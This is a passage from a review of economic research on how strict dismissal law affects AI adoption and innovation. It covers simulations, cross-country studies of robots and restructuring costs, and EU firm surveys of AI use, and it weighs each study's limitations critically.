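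Saint-Paul argues that strict dismissal law discourages people from founding research start-ups, even though these firms are often small enough to be exempt. He reasons that founders earn most of their reward when a larger company buys their start-up, and that large companies under strict rules are more reluctant to take on a risky venture.

Saint-Paul's argument fits Bartelsman and colleagues' finding that risky industries were smaller in countries with strict employment protection. Like their model, it applies more to building AI than to using it. Saint-Paul assumes that an inventor can neither sell a patent abroad nor produce there, whereas a German insurer can buy software from an American company on the day of its release. The model also doesn't show that incumbents in strict countries will be keen to cut costs with AI. In the model, the firm that finds a cheaper method is new to the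 product, and the old producer pays for the dismissals that follow, but an incumbent that automates its own work has to pay for them itself.

### AI in a job-search market

So far, none of these market models includes AI. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. It contains 300 people and 25 firms, each of which starts with eight positions. People take time to find openings and make roughly one application per period, while every unused AI system applies to five firms per period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant. They add positions when they expect an extra one to pay, and they replace an employee with AI when

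(wage − AI cost) × 12 > firing cost

Under the break-even rule, a firm replaces a worker with AI if the savings over twelve periods, without discounting, exceed the firing cost. In the main setting, the human wage is 1, AI costs 70% of that, and the firing cost is 2.0. Replacing a worker saves 3.6 before the firing cost, so firms do it. Fofanah ran every setting 30 times with and without AI. On average, AI reduced the number of people in work by 12.2 and raised unemployment by 4.1 percentage points.

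Fofanah then raised the firing cost to 8.0, which in effect banned dismissals. AI still reduced employment by 5.0 people, because firms used it to fill openings that people would otherwise have taken. Dismissals therefore account for 7.2 of the 12.2 lost jobs. At the lower firing cost, firms dismissed about 22 people per run. Of these, 94% eventually found work again, but while they searched they competed with other people for openings that often went to AI.

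These numbers depend heavily on the price of AI, and not in the direction one might expect.

| AI cost, as a share of the human wage | Fewer people in work | Dismissals per run | Total positions with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.2 | 22 | 312 |
| 80% | 20.9 | 22 | 297 |
| 90% | 22.4 | 0 | 290 |
| 100% | 27.7 | 0 | 277 |

Cheaper AI leads to more dismissals but fewer lost jobs overall, because firms expand and some of the new positions go to people. When AI costs 90% of the human wage or more, the saving no longer covers even the lower firing cost, so a ban on dismissals would not protect anyone. Even when AI costs the full human wage and firms choose the person in every tie, they still give many openings to AI, because the AI has already applied and a suitable person often has not. Limiting each AI system to one application per period made little difference.

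This result at equal prices is hard to carry over to real firms, because a company that saves nothing by using AI could wait for a suitable person to apply. Fofanah also did not test prices below 70% of the wage, although the AI in the earlier example costs a third of a salary. If AI cost less than a third of the wage, the saving over twelve periods would exceed 8.0, and even the firing cost that represents a ban would no longer prevent dismissals.

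The job losses also depend on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. At the headline price, AI reduces employment by 21.6 jobs if demand hardly responds, and by less than one job if it responds very strongly. Fofanah presents the simulation as a demonstration of a mechanism. It clearly does not describe an actual economy, since unemployment is about 28% before AI arrives and 32% afterwards. Firms in the simulation also ignore future firing costs when they hire. If they considered them, they would prefer AI for even more of the openings, and a ban on dismissals would save fewer than 7.2 jobs.

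### When adoption outruns retraining

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, asks when a delay in AI adoption could be worthwhile, whereas critics of strict EPL usually treat it as a loss. In the model, AI eventually takes over 35% of all work, however fast firms adopt it. Displaced workers have to retrain or otherwise adjust before they find a new job, and only a limited number can do this each year. When the queue is long, workers wait longer, and some give up and leave the labour force for good, for example through early retirement or disability benefits.

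Levy Yeyati compares a slow transition with a fast one. Going from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years in the slow transition and 4.4 years in the fast one. The economy can retrain at most 2.6% of the workforce a year, the same share that is displaced in the worst year of the slow transition. Of the displaced workers, 8% leave the labour force in the slow transition and 26% in the fast one.

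The fast transition also brings the productivity gains sooner. To offset the lost output, AI would have to raise labour productivity by a total of 12.0% by the time adoption is complete. To offset the loss in welfare, which counts free time after leaving work as worth 58% of the lost earnings, the required gain is 7.2%. Levy Yeyati takes two scenarios from OECD estimates, with gains of 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the larger gain would offset the welfare loss, and neither would offset the lost output.

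These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. The required gain for welfare is 3.8% if AI eventually does 25% of work, and 9.9% if it does 45%. Nobody has measured the retraining capacity of a whole economy, so Levy Yeyati had to assume it.

The case for slowing down is that firms ignore how each worker they displace lengthens the wait for everyone else in the retraining queue. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker costs the others 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 five years later. The worker's own loss brings the totals to 2.51 and 1.22 years. A firm that bears none of this cost will replace the worker at the peak even if doing so is only slightly more profitable than waiting five years. Society benefits from the earlier replacement only if the extra profit exceeds 1.29 years of earnings, the difference between the two totals.

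This gives a conditional argument for slower adoption, but not necessarily for firing costs, which do not appear in the model. A fixed firing cost is poorly suited to delaying adoption because the firm pays it whether it dismisses someone now or in five years. Suppose the cost equals 2.6 years' salary, Canton's figure for a Dutch restructuring. At the model's discount rate of 4%, a firm that waits five years from the peak saves about 0.35 years' salary, roughly a quarter of the saving needed to make it wait whenever waiting would benefit society. A high firing cost would probably do more by making firms rely on attrition, which spreads displacement over many years and sends fewer people into retraining.

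Doubling retraining capacity cuts the cost to others at the peak from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31, and the productivity gain needed to justify fast adoption from 7.2% to 3.4%. On these numbers, a country that combines easy dismissal with a large training system, as Denmark tries to do, has much less reason to slow AI adoption.

### Two predictions about market concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for most of a market's sales. The models support two opposite predictions about how strict EPL will affect concentration as AI spreads.

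On one view, strict rules handicap large incumbents and help entrants. In the earlier example, the entrant pays 20,000 euros a year for work that costs the incumbent 60,000, so it can charge less and take customers. Exemptions for small firms add to this advantage. If AI does half the work, nine people in Germany can handle as many claims as eighteen could without it, and their employer remains exempt from the general dismissal law.

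The incumbent may be harder to beat than this comparison suggests. Keeping its employee avoids the firing cost, so the work effectively costs it only 19,100 euros a year, the break-even price from the earlier example and slightly less than the entrant pays for AI. It therefore does better to cut prices than to dismiss staff, as long as it can finance the losses. An entrant that expects a price war may stay away. But if the incumbent loses so many customers that it has to dismiss people anyway, the firing cost is no longer a reason to avoid AI, and the incumbent may adopt it quickly for the remaining work.

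The opposite view is that strict rules protect incumbents, because they make it more expensive for a new firm to fail or to shrink after growing. In Mukoyama and Osotimehin's main calibration, the 3.6-month tax cuts annual job creation by new establishments from 6.4% of employment to 4.3%. A tax of two years' wages more than halves an entrant's chance of replacing an incumbent. Saint-Paul's point about buyouts also supports this view, since a start-up is worth less if large companies hesitate to buy it.

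The effects of firing costs depend heavily on whether closing firms actually pay them. In a model by Poschke (2007), firing costs that apply only to surviving firms raise growth, because weak firms then tend to close and make room for better ones. If closing firms have to pay as well, fewer firms close, and growth falls by 0.1 percentage points. A bankrupt start-up can't pay much severance, so firing costs may deter founders less than Mukoyama and Osotimehin's model implies, where every closing firm pays in full.

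Firing costs can reduce entry without raising concentration, because they also discourage the most productive firms from growing, which can stop any one of them from dominating a market. In Mukoyama and Osotimehin's model, incumbents survive for longer, but each firm makes a single product, so the model can't show whether the largest incumbents gain market share.

The two predictions partly concern different periods. Mukoyama and Osotimehin compare economies that have long adapted to their firing tax, while incumbents are handicapped when a new technology suddenly makes many of their employees unnecessary. That handicap is greatest soon after AI becomes good enough to do the work and shrinks as people leave, whereas the law deters entry and growth for as long as it is in force. In countries with strict laws, new firms could therefore gain market share at first, and the surviving firms could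 become harder to displace later.

This can happen only if entrants can compete with few employees, because the deterrent mainly affects companies that need many. Later evidence on the size of firms that use AI can help show how common such small competitors are.

An entrant can also be an established firm or its subsidiary. A large software company that moves into insurance has no claims handlers to dismiss, and neither does a subsidiary that an existing insurer sets up for its new business. If most entrants are companies like these, strict EPL could weaken the old leaders in a particular market while sales across the whole economy become more concentrated.

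## Comparisons of robots, digital technology and research spending across countries

In the models, strict dismissal rules can slow adoption, speed it up or change its direction, depending on prices, attrition and competition. Economists have compared countries to find out which effect is largest. The longest records cover industrial robots, other machinery and research spending, so this evidence is about how firms respond to dismissal costs in general rather than about AI.

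### Industrial robots in 19 countries

*Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) compares the United States and 18 European countries between 2006 and 2016. It divides the non-service part of each economy into eight industry groups, such as vehicles, food and textiles, and counts the robots that firms in each group added per thousand workers employed in 2006. The average number of robots per thousand workers rose from 6.7 to 12.7, but the median increase was only 1.5, so a few industries account for much of the growth.

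The measure of employment protection was a Cambridge University index that scores nine features of dismissal law from 0 to 1. For substantive limits on dismissal, France scored 1 in 2006, Britain 0.5 and the United States 0.

Traverso and colleagues expected two opposing effects. A robot is an expensive investment, and strict rules make any investment riskier because the firm can't easily cut staff if demand falls. But a robot also replaces people who can bargain. When a few well-protected workers can stop an expensive plant, they can demand a larger share of its earnings after the firm has paid for the equipment. Economists call this hold-up, and it gives firms with a lot of capital an extra reason to automate. The estimated relationship allows for both effects:

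robots added per 1,000 workers = −33.5 × protection + 12.4 × protection × capital intensity + other terms

Capital intensity is an industry's capital stock divided by its yearly sales. The other terms include income per head, education, the type of industry and the country's legal tradition.

In an industry with median capital intensity, moving from no employment protection to the maximum is associated with about 27 fewer added robots per thousand workers. Real countries differ by much less. A typical difference between them (one standard deviation, or 0.16 on the index) is associated with about 4.4 fewer, which is still large compared with the average increase of 6. For industries at the 90th percentile of capital intensity, the estimate for the full range shrinks to 15 and is no longer statistically significant. The link weakens as capital intensity rises, but it reverses only where capital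 exceeds 2.7 times yearly sales, well above the 1.5 times at the 90th percentile.

The estimates use 109 combinations of country and industry, but dismissal law differs only between the 19 countries. Traverso and colleagues also compared industries within the same country, which removes anything that affects a whole country equally. This comparison can't estimate the law's overall effect, but it can test whether strict rules favour robots more in capital-intensive industries. They still appeared to, though the estimate fell to 8.8 and was significant only at the 10% level.

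Hold-up should matter more as robots get better at replacing people, and Traverso and colleagues suggest that strict laws could eventually be associated with more robots instead of fewer. The positive term grew from 4.0 in 2006–2011 to 6.2 in 2011–2016, but the negative term also grew in size, from −14.0 to −23.6. The capital intensity at which the two cancel out rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8 times sales, so these data do not yet show a shift towards a positive link between strict laws and robot adoption.

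More robots would not necessarily raise productivity either. In the 1980s General Motors and Fiat invested heavily in automation to weaken union representatives on the shop floor, and both automated too much. A firm that buys AI mainly to reduce its workers' bargaining power could make the same mistake.

### Machines for low-skilled work

Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2017), in *Technology and labor regulations*, argue that strict rules affect which work firms mechanise. In their model, an employer learns how productive a worker is only after hiring them. It then keeps the worker or pays a firing cost, which is a fraction h of the wage. The firm keeps everyone whose productivity is above a threshold v:

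v × e^(v − m) = (1 − h) / h

Here m is the lowest productivity in the worker's group, and m is higher for skilled than for low-skilled workers. A higher firing cost lowers the productivity threshold below which firms dismiss workers in both groups, so firms keep more weak performers and get less work for each wage they pay. In the model, low-skilled work therefore becomes more expensive relative to skilled work.

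A firm uses a machine for a task whenever that costs less than using people. Some tasks need bigger machines than others, so the share of tasks that firms mechanise rises with the cost of labour. Strict employment protection laws therefore lead to more machines in low-skilled work and fewer in high-skilled work.

Alesina and colleagues' model predicts a small shift in mechanisation. Raising the firing cost from 10% to 30% of the wage increases the mechanised share of low-skilled tasks from about 67.8% to 68.6% and lowers the share for high-skilled tasks from 76.1% to 75.3%. A period in the model lasts about 30 years, so these firing costs equal roughly three and nine years' pay. These results use the example values from their welfare calculation and a value of 1.4, which they use elsewhere, for how easily buyers switch between the two kinds of output.

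Alesina and colleagues had no comprehensive data on which tasks machines perform, so they tested the model indirectly. In 15 countries between 1988 and 2005, high-skilled sectors had on average 3.4 times as much capital as low-skilled ones. A one-point increase in the OECD index was associated with a decrease of about 0.4 in this ratio. The association held after controlling for fixed differences between countries and for changes common to all countries in a given year.

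Alesina and colleagues' other tests gave less stable results. Stricter rules were associated with higher productivity in low-skilled sectors and, in some versions, lower productivity in high-skilled ones. Both links became statistically insignificant once they allowed for common yearly changes. So did the links with the numbers of high-skill and low-skill patents, although the ratio of high-skill to low-skill patents still fell under stricter rules. They call their results "somewhat mixed" but judge them positive overall.

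The model seems to predict more industrial robots under strict rules, because these robots mostly do manual production work, but Traverso and colleagues found fewer. Both could be right if strict rules reduce overall investment and shift what remains towards low-skilled work. The most robust result in Alesina and colleagues' study concerns a ratio that falls whether low-skilled sectors gain machines or high-skilled sectors lose them. This result is therefore consistent with the robot data, but it does not show that strict rules increase automation anywhere.

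The two studies also describe different situations. In Alesina and colleagues' model, firms never have to dismiss staff to make room for a machine, whereas factories in 2006 already had staff. In the earlier break-even example, a high firing cost discourages firms from replacing current workers with machines but encourages them to use machines for vacant jobs. This difference could reconcile the two studies, but neither tests it, because neither separates robots that replaced workers from robots on new production lines.

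Both studies are also imperfect guides to AI. The robot study leaves out services, where much of the work AI can do takes place. Alesina and colleagues' model implies that strict rules would encourage AI in basic customer service but discourage it in programming or legal analysis.

### What large companies pay to cut jobs

Coatanlem and Coste (2025), in *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity*, used the accounts of listed companies to estimate what companies actually pay to cut jobs, which legal indexes do not measure. They define the restructuring cost as the total employee-related cost of a job-cutting plan divided by the number of jobs cut, expressed in months of salary. In 2024, for example, the German chipmaker Infineon announced 500 job cuts in Germany and reported costs of €140 million, or €280,000 per job. Its average annual salary was €67,000, so each cut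 cost about 50 months' pay.

Coatanlem and Coste say they analysed about 250 plans. Their country sections list 183 outside Switzerland, and they considered 139 of these reliable enough to use. They weighted each plan by the number of jobs cut, so larger plans count more.

| Country | Plans used | Restructuring cost, in months' salary | Tech and biotech research, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
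| Spain | 12 | 63 | 0.1% |
| Italy | 16 | 52 | 0.1% |
| France | 15 | 38 | 0.4% |
| Germany | 18 | 31 | 0.6% |
| Netherlands | 17 | 31 | Not stated |
| Britain | 13 | 18 | 0.6% |
| Sweden | 16 | 10 | 1.2% |
| United States | 22 | 7 | 1.6% |
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 | 2.9% |
| Switzerland | 4 named | 2.5 | 1.8% or 3% |

*Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2024) put costs in countries with strict employment protection at about ten times the American level. The newer figures imply about four times for Germany and nine for Spain.

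The gap between Germany and the United States is probably real. The best evidence comes from Vallourec, a French steel tube maker that reports separate figures for each country. It paid 38 months' salary per job in France, 39 and 25 months in two German plans, and 2.3 months in the United States. Comparing plans within one company removes many differences in industry and management.

The exact averages are much less certain because the sample includes only listed companies that cut more than 100 jobs and whose accounts allowed a separate estimate for one country. In Italy and Spain, this skewed the sample towards banks, telecoms companies and former state monopolies, which often have strong unions and generous early retirement. Vodafone's Spanish plan cost 157 months' salary per job cut, while the small energy company Holaluz paid 2 months' salary. Coatanlem and Coste say that, in their business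 experience, Italian plans cost 24 to 30 months' salary, about half the average they calculated.

The American figures are based on a different measure of pay. US companies don't publish average salaries, so Coatanlem and Coste multiplied median total compensation, including shares and bonuses, by 1.5. This gave $420,000 a year at Dropbox. If severance depends mainly on basic salary, dividing it by total compensation makes it look smaller. Coatanlem and Coste found a similar gap between Europe and the United States when they used total personnel costs instead.

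Companies in countries with strict employment protection also take longer to cut jobs. In about 170 large plans to cut jobs in Germany, companies expected to need 4.3 years on average. By contrast, Meta announced 10,000 cuts in March 2023 and had completed most of them by May. Coatanlem and Coste note that several European countries also limit or complicate hiring for similar jobs after a dismissal, for example by giving former employees priority. These rules could affect AI adoption because some firms want to replace employees with new hires rather than reduce their workforce. In 2024, the American software company Intuit dismissed about 1,800 people and planned to hire 1,800 others as it focused on AI products.

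### Are dismissals really so cheap in Denmark and Switzerland?

The Danish average depends heavily on companies that reported no cost. The drugmaker Novo Nordisk cut 1,000 jobs in 2016 and 1,300 in 2018 without showing a restructuring cost in its accounts, and Ørsted, Vestas and Coloplast showed none for their plans either. Coatanlem and Coste counted these as zero because accounting rules require companies to disclose such costs, but a company may have included the payments in its ordinary expenses. Two Danish plans with clear figures cost 2.5 and 6.7 months.

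A later round of job cuts suggests that a severance cost of zero is too low for Novo Nordisk. In 2025 the company announced 9,000 job cuts worldwide, about 5,000 of them in Denmark, according to Eurofound's *Novo Nordisk* (2025), an entry in the EU agency's database of restructurings. BioSpace's *Novo Axes 9,000 Employees Worldwide* (2025) puts the one-off costs at 9 billion kroner, or 1 million per job. That is about 14 months' salary at the pay level implied by the figures for Alm Brand, a Danish insurer in the sample. The total includes asset write-downs and payments in other countries, so the Danish severance cost was probably lower, though still above zero.

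The Swiss figure has even weaker support. Coatanlem and Coste name only four plans in 25 years, none limited to Switzerland. Two are from the bank UBS, which cut 31,000 jobs after taking over Credit Suisse and reported costs of 1.1 and 1.7 months' salary. At least a third of the jobs were in Switzerland, and the paper puts typical costs in the other countries likely to be involved at 6 to 20 months. If a third of the cuts had been Swiss and had cost nothing, the average would still have been at least 4 months. An average of 1.7 months would require nearly three-quarters of the cuts to be Swiss and free. It seems more likely that the reported figures leave out part of the cost.

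### Restructuring costs and research spending

Coatanlem and Coste compared their estimates of restructuring costs with research spending by tech and biotech companies. Spending was lower in countries with higher costs, and a logarithmic curve explained 93% of the variation between countries.

This result holds without Denmark and Switzerland, since the same kind of curve explains about 95% of the variation among the seven remaining countries with a stated research figure. Another of the paper's claims, that Europe can match or exceed American research spending while keeping strong social protection, depends more on those two countries, because Sweden, the next-highest European spender, spends less than the United States.

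The research figures for small countries also depend on a few large companies. Coatanlem and Coste assign a company's worldwide research to its home country, so the Swiss figure includes laboratories that Roche and Novartis run in the United States and Japan. Denmark's economy is about a tenth the size of Germany's, so the same research budget raises the Danish percentage about ten times as much. Novo Nordisk's research raises Denmark's spending, and its unreported costs lower Denmark's restructuring average. The figures also combine biotech with tech, so they cannot show whether countries with cheap dismissal do well in software or mainly in medicines.

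The paper also gives inconsistent figures for Swiss research spending, 3% of GDP in the summary and 1.8% in the main text. Across the nine countries with stated figures, the curve explains about 94% of the variation with the higher number and 86% with the lower one.

### The cost of failed projects

Coatanlem and Coste explain the correlation with an example of five software projects. Each needs €20 million of investment. One succeeds and is worth €400 million, while four fail and their staff lose their jobs. They estimate the restructuring cost of each failure at €19 million in the United States and €85 million in Germany:

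United States: 400 − 5 × 20 − 4 × 19 = €224 million

Germany: 400 − 5 × 20 − 4 × 85 = −€40 million

The same projects make a large profit in one country and a loss in the other. This result depends on the assumption that every failed project has as many employees as a successful business with €100 million in yearly sales. If the failed projects had about 12% fewer staff, the German company would break even. With a quarter of the assumed staff, which seems more realistic for products that never found a market, it would gain about €215 million. High firing costs would still reduce the profit on risky projects but would rarely eliminate it.

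The paper's simulation applies the same idea to the past revenues of real companies. Coatanlem and Coste collected data on more than 4,200 firms from 2004 to 2023, but the main simulation uses about 770 of them, nearly all American. In the simulation, when a firm's revenue falls by more than 10%, it cuts its workforce in proportion. Attrition accounts for 5% of staff at no cost, and the firm pays restructuring costs for the rest. Software and hardware firms also replace 3% of their staff in other years to keep up with new technology.

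A hypothetical software company spends 40% of its revenue on personnel. When its revenue falls by 20%, it must pay to cut 15% of its staff. At German restructuring costs, the cuts take about 13% of a year's revenue, more than the 10% profit margin that the simulation assumes. At American costs, they take about 3%. The average results over all years are less extreme.

| Industry | Profit margin at German costs | Profit margin at US costs |
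|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals and biotech | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| Software | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| Technology hardware | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Cars | 9.0% | 9.8% |

The simulation shows that a given restructuring cost harms industries with unstable revenue more than mature ones. Coatanlem and Coste claim that it supports a strong causal link, but the cost is an assumption of the simulation, so the results can't confirm that dismissal law causes the cost or that firms invest less as a result. Firms in the simulation also cut jobs equally fast in both countries, whereas a real German company could hire more cautiously or rely more on attrition. The biotech result is particularly doubtful because revenue in that industry fell in 41% of the years, by 35% on average, and a drug developer with irregular income would not dismiss a third of its staff each time.

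*Failure Costs*, a sympathetic essay from Silicon Continent, compares Coatanlem and Coste's calculations with venture capital returns. The calculations imply that European restructuring costs lower yearly returns by four percentage points, and the gap between EU and American funds from 1998 to 2018 was five points. The similar size makes the explanation plausible, but a smaller market or fewer experienced investors could also produce the gap.

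The paper's historical evidence comes mainly from Denmark, where private research spending rose by 125% in the eight years from about 1995, compared with 60% in the United States and 40% in Germany. Coatanlem and Coste attribute the Danish increase to flexicurity. But the 1994 and 1998 reforms they name concerned labour market programmes and social policy, so they don't show the effect of cheaper dismissal. Finland, the home of Nokia, matched Denmark's growth over the same period.

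### The dispute over Europe's high-tech lag

These figures have had considerable political influence. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness cited high restructuring costs as a serious disadvantage in innovative industries, and the European Commission promised a study for 2026 based on company data. In November 2025 Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organisation, used the figures to argue that the cost of failure holds back European innovation, as Science|Business reported. Coatanlem and Coste list Lamy among the donors to the foundations that funded their work.

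In December 2025 the OECD said strict employment protection laws may be a key reason Europe lags in high-tech industries. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) replied that capital markets, the size of companies and markets, and public research explain more of the gap.

Coatanlem and Coste respond to such explanations mainly by pointing out that Denmark, Sweden and Switzerland do well despite being small European countries. They argue that market fragmentation, access to capital and public support do not differ fundamentally between Germany, Switzerland and Denmark, so these factors can't explain why Germany spends so much less. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a large home market is essential. It is weaker for software, where size matters most, because much of the Danish and Swiss success is in medicines sold worldwide. They also don't answer TUAC's points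 about capital and public research, since their comparison includes no measure of either.

TUAC's explanation has a similar gap. Even if Europe has less venture capital, job protection could still matter, since investors may avoid Europe partly because failure is expensive there. The evidence supports the OECD's word "potential", but not Coatanlem and Coste's stronger suggestion that reducing the cost of failure could be enough to close the innovation gap.

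The dispute is also mainly about creating technology rather than using it. Coatanlem and Coste propose looser rules only for high earners. This would make it easier to close a failed research project but would hardly change the cost of replacing ordinary claims handlers.

### Why comparing countries can't isolate dismissal law

Countries with strict dismissal rules often differ from flexible ones in many other ways, including collective bargaining, unemployment benefits, courts, education and sources of finance. To isolate the effect of the rules, economists need countries that are otherwise alike, and few exist. A comparison of ten countries that controls for five other factors leaves almost no information to estimate the effect of dismissal costs. Splitting the data by industry helps less than it seems to, because industries in the same country largely share the same law.

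Coatanlem and Coste use EPL in a broad sense that includes courts, works councils and the habits of negotiation between employers and unions, and they do not try to separate the law from these other influences. For example, Telefónica's 2021 plan in Spain cost more than nine years' salary per job because the company offered generous early retirement to long-serving staff aged 55 or over. Dismissal law probably strengthened the unions' position in the negotiations, but the payment also depended on the company's pension scheme and its past as a state monopoly.

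The link can also run in the opposite direction, from technology to restructuring costs. Because severance rises with length of service, young companies pay less per dismissal than old ones under the same law. In the American sample, young tech companies paid about 3 to 5 months' salary, while Verizon and Paramount paid 15 and 16. A country with many fast-growing tech companies will therefore have low average restructuring costs partly because it is good at technology. Traverso and colleagues mention that governments may also have shaped their labour laws in anticipation of technological change.

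Following the same countries over time would remove the effect of fixed differences between them, but dismissal laws change slowly. In the robot study, changes within countries made up only about 3% of the variation in the legal scores. When laws do change, other trends may change with them, which is why Alesina and colleagues found weaker results once they accounted for common yearly changes.

Comparing industries within each country avoids some of these problems. Bartelsman and colleagues used this approach to find that risky industries were smaller in countries with strict dismissal law, and Traverso and colleagues used it to compare industries with more and less capital. Low venture capital or weak universities can't explain differences between industries if they affect all industries equally. But a shortage of venture capital hurts risky industries most, and unions may be stronger in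 capital-intensive ones, so even with this approach, researchers can attribute the effect of another institution to dismissal law.

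## Surveys of AI use under strict and loose dismissal rules

Statistical offices across Europe now regularly ask firms whether they use AI, so economists can study how AI use relates to dismissal law directly, rather than inferring it from data on robots or research budgets. The countries differ in many ways besides their labour laws, but the surveys cover firms of different sizes, ages and industries, and comparing these groups helps to test whether dismissal costs are a likely explanation for differences in AI use.

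### AI use by country and firm size

In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). National rates ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42.0% in Denmark (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement*, 2025). Several countries have published figures for 2026, which show very fast growth.

| Country | Firms using AI in 2025 | Firms using AI in 2026 | Large firms using AI |
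|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | – | – |
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 83% in 2026 (100 or more staff) |
| Sweden | 35% | – | – |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | – |
| Ireland | 20% | – | 58% in 2025 |
| Czechia | about 17% | 35% | nearly 75% in 2026 |
| Italy | 16% | – | – |
| Latvia | 12% | 18.5% | 63% in 2026 |
| Poland | 8% | – | – |
| Romania | 5% | – | – |

The German figures come from Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) and the Finnish ones from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The Latvian figures come from *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), published by Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, and the Irish ones from Ireland's statistics office, the CSO. The Czech figures come from Prague Daily News' *Nearly 75% of Large Firms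 in the Czech Republic Use AI* (2026). The Italian ones come from a digest of Eurostat data by the telecom company Gruppo TIM, *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

The ranking of countries by AI use appears to support critics of strict dismissal rules. Denmark and Sweden are near the top, and Coatanlem and Coste estimated that large companies pay about 3 months' salary for each job they cut in Denmark and about 10 in Sweden. Italy, where they estimated 52 months, is below the EU average.

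Germany doesn't fit this pattern. Cutting a job there costs about 31 months' salary, yet German firms used AI more than the EU average in 2025, and their rate rose by 11 percentage points in the following year. Ireland has fairly light dismissal rules but only an average rate of AI use. Dutch restructuring costs are in the middle of the range, but Canton, using a different survey, puts AI use in the Netherlands at about 13%, lower than in other European countries.

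Some of the differences between countries reflect their mix of industries. *AI adoption by firms in Luxembourg* (2026), from the research institute LISER, analyzed more than 3 million company websites and found that 23% of firms in Luxembourg used AI. Adjusting for the country's large financial sector reduced the rate to 14.3%, close to Germany's 14.8%.

Large firms use AI far more than small ones. Across the OECD, more than 52% of large firms used it in 2025, compared with 20% of all firms, according to Kommersant's *Эксперты ОЭСР выявили зависимость внедрения ИИ от размера предприятий* (2026). *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind in every European country studied. Strict dismissal laws therefore at most reduce a lead that large firms have for other reasons, such as more money, data and specialist staff.

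### Canton's comparison of firms

Canton's study is the most direct test of whether dismissal law affects AI use. It uses a 2025 Eurobarometer survey, run by the European Commission, of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere. Canton matched each firm with the OECD's score for how strictly its country regulates collective dismissals of permanent staff. The main estimates use 12,096 firms.

Canton used a multilevel probit model, which has roughly this form:

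probability that a firm uses AI = Φ(a + b × strictness + controls + country effect)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The controls account for differences in productivity, industry, firm size and exports, and for how easily firms say they can find people with the right skills. "Multilevel" means that the model groups firms, in this case by country. The country effect stands for anything else that makes all firms in a country more or less likely to use AI. Without it, several hundred Danish firms would count as several hundred separate tests of Danish law, and the result would look far more certain than it is.

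In a probit model, the effect of stricter rules on a firm depends on how likely the firm was to use AI anyway. Canton therefore reports the average effect across all firms, shown here in percentage points.

| | AI | Cloud computing | Digital security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective dismissal rules one point stricter | −9.5 | −1.9 (not significant) | −9.9 |
| Firm is a start-up | +17.1 | +9.8 | +9.3 |
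| Firm is a scale-up | +3.2 | +2.5 | +2.2 |

In a country that scores one point higher on the OECD's scale, a sixth of its full range, nine or ten fewer of every 100 otherwise similar firms use AI. The extra point could come from a longer waiting period, a duty to consult a public authority or some other rule, so the estimate can't show which rule matters.

If stricter dismissal rules caused the whole 9.5-percentage-point difference in AI use, a country one index point stricter would be about ten months behind at Germany's recent pace of growth and seven months behind at Finland's. Dismissal law can't plausibly explain the widest gaps in Europe. Denmark's rate in 2025 was 37 percentage points above Romania's, and at 9.5 percentage points per index point, a gap that size would require a difference of almost four index points, or nearly two-thirds of the scale.

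Start-ups were 17.1 percentage points more likely to use AI, while scale-ups (fast-growing firms) were only 3.2 points more likely. The start-ups' advantage was almost twice as large for AI as for cloud computing or digital security. This fits the argument that a firm with few existing staff can more easily build its work around AI.

Canton also concludes that strict protection hinders start-ups and fast-growing firms less than others. The averages in the table don't establish this, because they combine all countries, and the conclusion requires start-ups' advantage in AI use to be larger in strict countries than in flexible ones. Start-ups could also use more AI because many of them were founded to sell it.

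### Why large incumbents might hold back

Canton also found that AI use rises more steeply with firm size in countries where collective dismissal is easier. Adoption rates among small and medium-sized firms differ much less between countries. This would be expected if the main obstacle were the cost of reorganising a large workforce.

The working paper *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* explains the pattern with a general equilibrium model, in which wages and prices adjust to what all firms do. Firms differ in productivity, and a firm adopts a technology only if its productivity is above a threshold. Restructuring costs raise this threshold. After adopting, some firms hire more people and others cut staff. If restructuring costs rise with a firm's scale, even highly productive incumbents may be better off not adopting, though new firms can still introduce the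 technology.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Canton's model, shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI system costs 200,000 euros to set up and saves 10,000 euros per employee over its lifetime. If reorganising costs nothing, the system pays for itself in any firm with more than 20 employees. If reorganising costs 2,000 euros per employee, the net saving falls to 8,000 euros per employee and a firm needs more than 25 employees. If it costs 12,000 euros per employee in firms with more than 500 staff, none of those firms will adopt the system. In most models of this kind, more productive firms are also larger, so the most productive firms don't adopt.

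The example depends on the cost per employee rising with firm size. A firm with ten times as many employees may pay ten times as much to reorganise, but it also saves ten times as much. Each job could cost more to cut in a large firm because its plans are more likely to trigger the rules on collective dismissal, and because small firms are often exempt from parts of the law. TUAC's *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026) notes that larger firms also have wider collective bargaining and stronger job protection. But a large firm usually has more vacancies to which it can move people whose work AI has taken over.

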